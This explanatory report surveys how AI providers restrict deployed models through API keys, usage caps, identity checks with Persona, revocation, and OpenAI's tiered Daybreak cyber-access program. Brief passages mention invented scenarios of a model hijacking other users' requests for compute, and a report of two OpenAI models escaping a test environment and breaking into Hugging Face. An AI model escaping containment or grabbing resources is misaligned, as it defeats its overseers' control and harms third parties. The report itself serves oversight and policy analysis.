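# Restricting access to a deployed AI model: tiered access, usage caps, identity checks and account revocation

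## What can a provider restrict without switching a model off?

Most people who use a large AI model never have a copy of it. A company, called the provider, runs the model on computers it owns or rents, and users reach the model over the internet through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can refuse some requests and answer the rest.

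An access control is any limit that a provider sets on who may use a model, how much, or for which tasks, while the model stays online. Providers mainly use four controls. Identity verification ties an account to a real person or firm by checking an official document, a face or business records. A trusted-access program gives vetted users more capabilities or fewer refusals than ordinary accounts get. Usage caps limit volume, and revocation disables an account or one of its keys. Full shutdown goes further and withdraws the model from all users, including those who did nothing wrong.

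### The path of a request

A small firm whose software summarises contracts with a provider's model must first open an organization account, the customer record under which the provider groups the firm's users, projects and API keys. A project is a workspace for one piece of work. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use the model, with the use charged to the account. The firm's software attaches its key to every request. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* explains that each OpenAI project has its own keys, and that the user who owns a key can restrict what it does, for instance by letting it read data but not change any.

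A provider can refuse a request as soon as its server reads the caller's key. According to OpenAI's *Error codes*, a request fails with status 401, which web servers return when they cannot accept a caller's credentials, if the key has been revoked or deleted or the caller has left the organization. OpenAI returns status 403 to callers in countries it does not serve, and a customer can tell OpenAI to reject requests from outside a chosen list of internet addresses.

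A valid key may not cover the model that a request names. According to the *Model permissions* guide from Groq, another provider, the system checks first whether the organization allows the model, then whether the project does. A project can therefore narrow the organization's choice but not widen it. OpenAI also lets customers choose which models each project may use. These settings mostly help customers control their own staff's access, but a provider could use the same kind of check to open a strong model to some accounts and not others.

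A provider can also cap how much a customer uses a model. A rate limit caps use over a short period, such as requests per minute, and a usage quota caps total use over a longer one, such as a billing month. OpenAI returns status 429 for both, with details that identify which limit the customer hit. A firm that has sent requests too quickly only needs to wait, but one that has spent its prepaid credit must add more, and one that has reached the monthly limit OpenAI assigned it must ask for a higher one. The firm can also set lower limits for itself, though OpenAI warns that enforcement lags, so spending can slightly exceed them. All these limits apply to the organization or project, not the individual, so one employee's runaway script can lock out the whole office. When its servers are overloaded, OpenAI returns status 503 instead, which has little to do with the customer's conduct.

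If the request clears all this, the model begins to answer, subject to the same refusals and automated filters that ordinary accounts face. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes how this works for its Claude models. The model may decline in ordinary prose, or a classifier, an automated filter that checks the exchange while the answer is being sent to the user, may stop the answer partway. A classifier's refusal arrives with status 200, the code for success, and a note of the policy category, so software that only counts errors will miss it. Sending the same request to the same model again usually brings another refusal, so Anthropic advises customers to retry on a different Claude model.

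None of these refusals touches the model. While the firm's software is waiting out a rate limit, the next customer gets an answer.

### Four controls between full service and full shutdown

Tiered access, usage caps, identity checks and account revocation all fall between giving everyone unlimited use of every function of a model and giving no one access. They differ a good deal in how quickly they work and whom they inconvenience.

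| Control | What it acts on | How fast it takes effect | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Who | Before first use for new accounts; for existing ones, only after the provider asks for documents and checks them | Every honest applicant, above all those without the right papers |
| Trusted-access program | For what | Slowly when it admits people, since someone must vet them; quickly when it removes them | Specialists outside the program, whose legitimate work meets refusals |
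| Usage caps | How much | Within the minute for rate limits; with a slight lag for monthly spending | Heavy users |
| Revocation | Whether at all | From about the next request, once the provider has decided | The account holder and everyone who relies on the account holder's software |

These speeds are only for cutting off access, and finding out which account to cut off can take far longer. If the provider revokes the contract firm's account, the firm's clients, who may never have heard of the provider, also lose the service.

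### Why the provider has to host the model

These restrictions depend on the provider keeping the model's files while users only send and receive text. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) bases a theory on this arrangement. AI researchers were then debating which models and code to publish. Shevlane thought the debate too narrow, because a trained model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A provider can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

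He argues that publishing only part of the information about a model does not achieve the same thing. Good and bad uses require the same knowledge, so users learn either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they released the model without the final piece of code, which generates text. A determined person could find a substitute for that code online, while everyone else had a chatbot that could not reply. Developers who change their minds also cannot recall published files, and anyone who has the files can pass them on.

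Shevlane calls the alternative structured access, which needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be technical or procedural: a developer who does not want a model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it that way. Controls on modification and reproduction keep users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Shevlane also allows for versions that run on the user's own machine. A developer can, for example, train a model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key, or sell licences that expire. But he considers this approach much weaker, because the developer cannot monitor what happens on someone else's computer. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the four controls this report covers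 have almost no effect.

Shevlane admits that hosting also leaves a great deal of power with the company that does it, but replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argues that open release spreads power less evenly than its supporters suppose, because each user is free to use the technology but has no say over how others use it. That last point seems right, but a hosting company still sets the rules alone until an outside body steps in. One government did so in 2026, and its order against two Claude models covered only some users.

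### Planning the response in advance

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, describes how providers can use the same tools in an emergency, when testing before release has missed a danger or users have found ways to make a released model more capable. It calls such a response a deployment correction and sorts the options into five categories.

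The mildest restrictions apply to users. A provider can block particular people or groups, or use an allowlist to keep approved customers connected when everyone else loses access. Frequency limits cap the prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications. Capability restrictions weaken the product by filtering outputs, withdrawing fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data), or shortening the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Use restrictions prohibit certain high-stakes applications. Shutdown is the most severe step and ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power to destroying the files.

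The list runs roughly from mild to severe, but O'Brien and colleagues call it a toolbox and do not intend providers to work through it in order. They suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) presents the scheme as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine, and adds that they need continuous logging and monitoring to support these measures.

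Three invented scenarios illustrate how a provider might restrict a model or, if that isn't enough, shut it off. In the first, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, users build autonomous agents on the model, and some of those agents run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the cap for everyone except safety-critical customers on its allowlist, such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later. In the second, attackers use a leaked model to defeat another company's filters. That company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but concludes that the attackers could break into their accounts and removes the model for everyone. In the third, the model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. An automatic trigger cuts off all but a few essential customers, but the fault continues among them, so the security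 team shuts the model down.

In two of these three stories, a full shutdown replaces the partial restriction, though stories prove nothing about real incidents. An allowlist protects against bad customers, but it does not help much when attackers can take over a good customer's account or when the fault lies in the model.

Much of the framework covers what a developer should do before anything goes wrong. The developer should write down the dangers it expects and the evidence that would trigger a response to each. In O'Brien and colleagues' example, proof that someone has used the model to design a dangerous pathogen might lead to an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers keep the current model and everyone else goes back to the previous one. Customers in sensitive fields need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should reserve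 the developer's right to restrict service and include exceptions to any uptime guarantee, so that the guarantee does not push the developer into restoring a dangerous model early. Partner companies that hold the model's files should commit to following the developer's decisions.

The plan must also specify who decides on each response. Some responses have to be automatic, because nobody can recall a pathogen design once the user has received it. Others need judgement, and one suggested model for sharing that authority is Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line.

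They acknowledge that a company might still hesitate to restrict a model, because doing so costs revenue and customers may move to a less careful competitor. They worry that companies will be slower to act once many businesses depend on their models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before other businesses had come to depend on them. They also doubted, in 2023, that companies' existing tools would be enough in a catastrophe. One of their ideas now works on a small scale. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when a filter blocks a request to Claude Opus 5, the conversation can move to another Claude model if the customer has opted in.

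### Misuse, copying and scarce capacity

Providers use these controls for three purposes, which their own explanations tend not to separate. Anthropic says its API limits exist to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity". OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists abuse, fair access and server load as reasons. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the service with requests to disrupt it, which is closer to a capacity problem than to, say, a user seeking help with malware.

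Preventing misuse means keeping dangerous help away from people who would act on it. A daily cap high enough that honest customers never notice it will not stop someone who may need only ten answers, so vetting and filters matter more than usage caps here.

A provider can cap how much each user uses a model, which can help prevent others from copying its abilities. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Each output may be harmless, but the copier needs a great many of them, which is why Shevlane lists quotas among the defences against what he calls model stealing. A provider may also ration use because computing capacity is scarce, regardless of users' intentions or what they do with the answers.

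Anthropic's filters separate the first two purposes more clearly than its usage limits do. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories for requests that could enable cyber or biological harm, and separate ones for requests that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning and for requests that could help build a competing model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in security, the life sciences and machine learning can also set off the filters. To make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive, it charges for requests that its biology, distillation and rival-development filters block before any output. It reports that false alarms were rarest in those categories as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for requests that the cyber filter blocks at that stage, presumably because that filter catches more legitimate work.

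## What does identity verification establish about a user?

Suppose the small firm that summarises contracts wants a model that OpenAI offers only to verified customers. OpenAI sends the firm's founder to Persona, a US company that checks identities for other businesses, and she photographs her passport and her face. Afterwards OpenAI knows some things about her fairly well, but no more than before about what she means to do with the model.

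### From a passport to an account

According to *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, a walkthrough by the software company ax Inc., the founder first agrees to let Persona process her biometric data. She then picks her country of residence and a type of document, photographs the document and scans her face. If verification succeeds, her settings page on OpenAI's platform shows "Organization Verified".

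A photograph of a passport is evidence that a government issued a passport to someone with that name and date of birth. Persona checks the details against official databases and other information the applicant supplied, according to a description that a user copied into *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company refuses photocopies, screenshots and scans, presumably because a thief can get a picture of someone's passport much more easily than the passport itself. Even a genuine passport doesn't prove that the applicant is the person it was issued to.

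The selfie is meant to show that the person submitting the document is its owner. Persona looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera, which the industry calls liveness detection, and compares the face with the portrait on the document. Two photographs of one person are never identical, so someone has to decide how close a match is close enough. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more honest people whose portraits are out of date. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, urged standards bodies to reconsider how far they trust selfie checks that have no second safeguard, because AI makes it easier to fool them with faked faces.

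Persona reports its result, and the provider makes its own decision, which can go the other way. If the provider approves, it attaches the status to an account. It now knows that the founder sat in front of a camera on one particular day while signed in to her firm's organization account. It does not know who is using the account a month later, who may be a colleague or someone who has stolen the firm's API key. (Hardware passkeys, which tie each sign-in to a physical device, help with part of that problem.)

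An identity check gives good evidence that a real person exists and took part, but it does not automatically show that the person is a new customer. Someone with a passport and a driving licence could verify twice, using a different document each time. To notice this, the provider or Persona has to compare each applicant with earlier ones.

Verifying a user's name makes them accountable only as far as someone can act on it. The provider can refuse the user's next application and give their details to the police when the law requires. If the user paid someone else to sit for the camera, the name leads to the wrong person. A passport shows nationality and a residence permit shows where the holder has permission to live, but neither shows where the holder lives or where they are sending requests from.

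Identity documents don't show intentions, so they can't distinguish someone planning a first crime from anyone else. Screening against lists of known suspects comes closest to showing intentions, and Persona sells it. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reported that researchers had counted 269 kinds of check in Persona's code, including face recognition against watchlists and searches for bad press in 14 categories, among them terrorism and espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that clients don't have to use all of these options. Even the full set would find only people who have already come to someone's attention.

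### OpenAI's limit of one organization per person

OpenAI introduced the Verified Organization status in April 2025 as a condition for using some of its most advanced models. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that applicants needed a government ID from one of more than 200 supported countries. One ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, and some organizations would not qualify. OpenAI said it added the requirement because a small minority of developers used its API in ways that broke its policies. Singh thought the rule might also protect OpenAI's intellectual property. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had taken large amounts of data through the API in late 2024, possibly to train its own models.

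OpenAI's limits on unverified customers fit a worry about copying. According to one user in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, unverified customers in the three lower usage tiers (levels that rise with a customer's spending) could not use the new o3 and o4-mini models. Unverified customers in the top two tiers could use them but not receive running summaries of the models' reasoning. These summaries are good material for training a rival model and probably matter less to someone who only wants one dangerous answer.

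Limiting each ID to one organization every 90 days slows people down without stopping them, since one passport could verify about four organizations a year. By October 2026 OpenAI instead let an individual verify only one account or organization, and it may block the access of anyone who tries to verify more. This makes a ban harder to escape, but it also seems awkward for a consultant who runs separate accounts for three clients, or for a founder who once verified a hobby project.

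OpenAI now checks businesses as well. It compares a firm's legal name, address and tax or registration number with official records, and may ask the applicant to show that she has authority to act for the firm. Some products require this check, some the personal one and some both, while advertisers need only the business check. The business check can show that a firm exists and that the applicant speaks for it, which a passport cannot. OpenAI also asks what the firm does and how it intends to use the service, but an applicant can lie about both.

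OpenAI does not require verification for every service. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had, and those who pass may still need a separate review for a particular model. Approval for one product doesn't necessarily carry over to another. OpenAI will not manually override a result or give details of a particular decision, and it allows retries or appeals only in some cases.

### Anthropic's checks on Claude users

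OpenAI asks for documents from anyone who wants certain products. Anthropic, by its own account, mostly asks people whose behaviour has caught its attention. It began using Persona for this in April 2026, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) described Claude as the first major AI chatbot to require such checks. (OpenAI's rule was a year old by then, but it covered the API.)

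Anthropic has described in more than one way when it asks users for ID. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, users might see a prompt when they open certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or because of other safety and compliance measures, which covers nearly any case. A spokesperson was more specific in April, saying that the company asked for ID in a small number of cases where it saw signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. In June Anthropic announced a new privacy policy, and another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said that the check applied to accounts the company had flagged but not banned. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic presented the check as a way for those users to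 appeal.

The new policy took effect on 8 July. It covers Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions (Techzine, *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, 2026). By the end of August, though, Anthropic was also describing a check for organizations, which must supply a registration number and a representative's photo ID.

An ID check is a slightly odd way to handle an appeal. It will expose someone who opened an account under an invented name, and that may be most of what Anthropic wants. But if an automated system has flagged a biologist for asking about viruses, her passport doesn't help anyone decide whether the flag was right. Passing the check doesn't protect an account either. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed reasons the company might ban someone after verification, including repeated policy violations,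 use by someone under 18 and an account opened from an unsupported location.

Persona collects the ID and selfie and stores them on its own systems. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and for how long. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy or store the images. It also promises not to train models on them or share them for marketing. Persona may use the data for the check itself and to prevent fraud, and either company may have to disclose it under a legal order.

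The privacy policy also covers face templates, which are measurements of a face that software can compare with other faces. Anthropic promises to keep personal data only as long as reasonably necessary. But according to CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users*, the policy sets no retention periods for the documents, selfies or templates, so users cannot tell from it when Persona will delete their data.

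### Where a customer is and who owns it

Providers also exclude customers by country. They can check the internet address a request comes from, the country that issued the applicant's ID, or the location of a company's registered office, but these can differ. For example, a Brazilian student in Paris has a Brazilian passport and a French internet address.

These identity checks do not show who controls a company. Anthropic's terms already barred use from certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, extended the ban to organizations whose ownership puts them under the control of such a region, wherever they operate. That includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered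 there.

Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel Chinese-controlled companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also fears that they could use Claude to build tools for hostile militaries, or distil it to speed up their own AI development. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the ban the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. The ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Anthropic's concerns are probably sincere if it is willing to risk that much revenue, although keeping Claude away from Chinese competitors also serves its commercial interest.

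The rule depends on who controls a user's firm, not on the user's nationality. It covers a French engineer at a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore but not a Chinese engineer at a French company, so a passport check won't find the cases Anthropic cares about. A business register may not either. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a Dutch software firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the Dutch firm, which is less than a majority. But it can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the Dutch firm's other owners. Anthropic doesn't spell out how it counts indirect stakes, but it names control as the general test and majority ownership as one case of it, so the Dutch firm is probably barred. Finding this out requires tracing the owners through registers in several countries, and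 those owners may prefer to stay hidden.

### Refused customers and leaked documents

Mistakes in these checks mainly affect people who have done nothing wrong. A user signing as Mike L wrote in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that Persona confirmed his documents on 8 August 2025, but OpenAI then refused him without giving a reason or letting him try again. This is one customer's account, and OpenAI may have had reasons it chose not to share. Still, someone in his position cannot find out whether the refusal was due to a rule or an error.

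Other complaints on the forum have simpler causes. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a customer who had used his ID to verify his personal account could not then verify his business account, the one that mattered. Someone replied that he should use another ID or wait 90 days. In *Unable to reset the verification link*, another user had gone more than a month without access to o3 on a work account and was paying for it through a personal one. Several people failed verification once, one because of a blurry licence photo, and then kept receiving the same expired link.

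Five complaint threads listed under dalisoft's *Organization could not be verified* (2025) had gathered 170 replies and about 16,600 views by mid-October 2025. Nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many customers passed without trouble. Even a low error rate can matter. If a check wrongly refused one in 200 honest applicants, 5,000 out of every million would lose access.

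Some people cannot complete identity verification because they lack an accepted document. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse digital driving licences and temporary paper ones, so a driver waiting for a replacement card may have no valid ID to submit. OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorization cards, which helps immigrants. Anthropic used to let users take the selfie with a computer's webcam, but by August 2026 it was asking them to have a phone with a camera.

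Anyone who passes an identity check leaves behind copies of documents that somebody could steal. Discord, a chat platform, let users appeal its judgment of their age by sending a photo of their ID, which an outside contractor, 5CA, reviewed. In 2025, an intruder got into the customer-support data and tried to extort a ransom. Discord estimated in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the breach might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users.

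SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reported that the attackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos. Discord disputes that number and regards it as part of the extortion. It blames 5CA for the breach, but 5CA denies that anyone broke into its systems, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025). Even by Discord's count, 70,000 users had their IDs exposed because they had contested a decision. Anthropic's checks also collect documents from people who appeal, though Persona keeps the images on its own platform.

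There is no comparable report of stolen documents at Persona. Researchers did find nearly 2,500 of its files on an open server in February 2026, but Gioino describes them as the program code for its web pages. Song said that every user's device already receives that code and that Persona did not consider the exposure a major vulnerability. He may well be right. The episode mostly hurt trust, as did the news that a fund co-founded by Peter Thiel, the investor behind the surveillance contractor Palantir, had invested in Persona. Persona says that Thiel has no role in running it, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

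A user can change a stolen password in a minute. Replacing a passport takes weeks, and nobody can replace a face.

### Is the trade worth it?

The providers' best argument for identity checks is that they make it harder for banned users to return and for anyone to create fake accounts. A banned user would otherwise need only a new email address, and people could avoid a per-account limit by opening more accounts. When a provider checks identity, each new account needs another person's documents. The provider can also offer a stronger model to people it could identify later if something went wrong, which may deter some of those who would misuse it. Most users are never asked to verify their identity.

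Critics reply that this asks honest customers to hand over permanent and sensitive data based on promises they cannot check. One developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, who was trying to start a company alone, decided to prepare alternatives to OpenAI because he did not want his customers to depend on a supplier that might cut him off without explanation. Others object to Persona itself, or to having no choice about which company to trust with their documents.

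Both sides have a point, but the providers could support theirs better. Neither OpenAI's help page nor Anthropic's gives figures for the abuse these checks have prevented or the honest users they have refused. The case for a check is stronger when it guards an unusually dangerous capability than when it guards an image generator, which *OpenAI Non-Announcement* also lists among the tools OpenAI held back. The case is weakest when a provider treats a valid passport as a sign of good character.

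### Proving that someone is one person

Much of what providers gain from ID checks comes from counting people, which does not require names. In August 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed a tool for this called a personhood credential, a digital token that lets its holder prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing anything else. Researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft were among the proposal's leading authors. Eight months later, OpenAI began asking its own customers for passports.

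In a credential system, the issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder must appear at each service under a separate pseudonym. It must be impossible to link these pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. A government might, for example, issue a credential to everyone who has a tax number. It would know who had received one but not where they used it.

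In one common design, the credential holder's phone stores a secret number, *s*. When she signs up with a service called *d*, the phone computes a pseudonym *P* = *F*(*s*, *d*), where *F* is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that *P* comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. If she tries to open another account with the same service, the phone produces the same *P*, so the service recognises it and any ban on her still applies. A different service has a different *d* and therefore receives a different *P*, and the two pseudonyms look unrelated.

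An AI provider could use personhood credentials to cap usage per person instead of per account, or to keep a banned user out, without holding anyone's passport. Adler and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot get these credentials for themselves, because they cannot appear in person at an office or break the cryptography. They suggest that governments build credentials on top of existing documents such as digital driving licences, and they ask policymakers to decide which services should accept a credential in place of an ID check. They fear that without such credentials, institutions will turn to systems that link people's legal identities to everything they do online.

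Issuing one credential per person does not guarantee one account per person. If a service accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to open three accounts. People can also lend or sell their credentials, so one buyer can acquire many pseudonyms. Whoever issues credentials gains power over who counts as a person online, which is why Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one. They also stress that people without access to an issuer must not lose access to services.

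Claude's age check is similar to a personhood credential but simpler, and it is already in use. When Anthropic suspects that a user is under 18, it disables the account and lets the user prove otherwise through Yoti, an age-verification company. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked the user's age, and Anthropic learns only whether the user passed. Anthropic evidently finds that enough for this purpose. The user still has to trust Yoti to delete the images, whereas a personhood credential would rely on cryptography to keep services from learning who the user is.

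A personhood credential cannot show that a company in Singapore has a Chinese parent, or that an applicant who wants help finding software flaws works for a hospital's security team. A provider that wants to open a stronger model to security specialists still has to ask applicants who they are and what they do.

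## How do trusted-access programs decide who gets stronger capabilities?

A hospital's security team might ask a model to look for flaws in the software that holds its patients' records, and someone planning to steal those records could send an identical request. A provider that judges only the text has to help both or refuse both. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", and in it OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered honest security work. OpenAI's solution was to consider the person as well as the text, so that vetted users would get fewer refusals.

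### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI began the program as a pilot on 5 February 2026. Individuals could join by passing an automated identity check, and researchers who needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company was extending its trusted-access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by April. It added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Customers in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can examine software for flaws without its source code.

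By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Ordinary customers used GPT-5.5 with the usual refusals and filters, called standard safeguards. Vetted defenders used the same model with looser filters. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and which was only slightly more skilled than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with two requests. The first asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the demonstration and a vulnerable test server to run it on. The second request asked the model to try the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 with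 trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to carry out the attack and tested it on the local server.

The second request, as OpenAI published it, doesn't mention who owns the website. The model could not have determined whether the attack was a legitimate test, so OpenAI was relying on the checks it made before granting access and on watching what the customer did afterwards.

OpenAI launched a set of security products called Daybreak on 11 May, and on 10 August it moved the access program under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two resulting tiers. Like Anthropic, OpenAI both runs filters outside the model and trains the model to decline some requests. Daybreak Blue removes the filters, while Daybreak Red gives access to models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, that OpenAI has trained to decline less often.

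### What an applicant has to show

According to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, any member of the hospital's staff can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Governments and individuals have their own forms. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, so it has since narrowed Red to businesses, with a few exceptions.

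OpenAI may ask what security work the hospital's staff can do, which defensive tasks they have in mind and which organization account they will use. It weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Signing a contract or buying a subscription does not guarantee approval.

Beyond the passport and business checks, a known employer or a public record of reporting security flaws would presumably help an applicant. OpenAI also requires customers to sign legal attestations that they will do only authorized work. These won't stop someone willing to lie, but they give OpenAI a clear reason to revoke that person's access later.

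Approval applies to a purpose as well as a customer. The hospital may use Daybreak only on systems that it owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, and only through the accounts and projects named in its approval. OpenAI forbids the hospital to resell or share its access, or to build it into anything that outsiders use. If the hospital ran its patient chatbot through an approved project, patients whom OpenAI had not vetted would also get the looser safeguards.

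Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that OpenAI lets Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build the models into security products and use them in work for clients. OpenAI presumably has to rely on these companies' judgement about who their clients are.

After OpenAI approves the hospital, an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or API projects. OpenAI advises leaving it off for everyone else. A member of the security team then switches it on in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or a program specifies it in its request. If anyone skips a step, the standard refusals still apply.

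This makes sense because a hospital may have thousands of employees and only five security specialists. It also limits what an AI agent can do by accident. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Shivam (2026) noted in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that OpenAI had been testing them with reduced refusals for cyber requests.

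### Which models each tier unlocks

This is a simplified version of the table on OpenAI's help page as of 30 November 2026. Some safeguards apply even to Red customers, so "reduced refusals" never means that the model will answer everything.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
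| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for customers who already had access |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
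| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

A hospital with only Blue approval gets fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol, but on the newest models it is treated like any other customer. The help page doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a Critical model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and devise attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

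Blue removes the filters and relies on the model's training to make it refuse the worst requests. That may be an acceptable risk when the model is only moderately good at hacking. But if someone tricks a stronger model into ignoring its training, no filter remains to stop the answer. Blue also has many more members than Red, including individuals. OpenAI may therefore have decided to drop the filters for Astra only where it had examined a whole organization. It treats GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra the same way, presumably because it considers them similarly capable.

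OpenAI had suggested that this would be temporary. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company planned to start with a small group of testers, including the US government, and to widen access through Blue once it was confident of the model's "calibration". Three months later, only Blue users in organizations that also held Red approval had reduced refusals on Astra, and the two GPT-6.2 models did not offer reduced refusals even to those users.

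OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, refusing them a wider range of requests that could serve either attack or defence. A user's standing with OpenAI can now mean that they get more or less help from the same model than the average customer does.

On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, and also rated it Critical. According to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer the same day and planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all of them within weeks. At the end of November, Red customers still needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

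OpenAI must also verify the customer's security setup, and by default API requests must come from approved network addresses. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep their requests or the model's answers. A project with that agreement can use GPT-6 Cyber only after the customer sets up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing, presumably so that OpenAI can still check for misuse.

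IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that OpenAI monitors cyber tasks specifically, checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authorized, and limits requests that could severely harm essential services. The second measure addresses the weakness in the May example, where the request did not show whether the customer had permission to attack the website.

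### What OpenAI's completion rates measure

In August OpenAI tested how often each setting would carry out advanced security requests, such as getting past a login, gaining administrator rights on a machine or linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Blue made almost no difference in this test. Since it removes the filters, nearly all the remaining refusals must have come from the model's own training. The test contained only advanced requests, so Blue may still help a great deal with the work OpenAI recommends it for, such as reviewing code or analysing malware.

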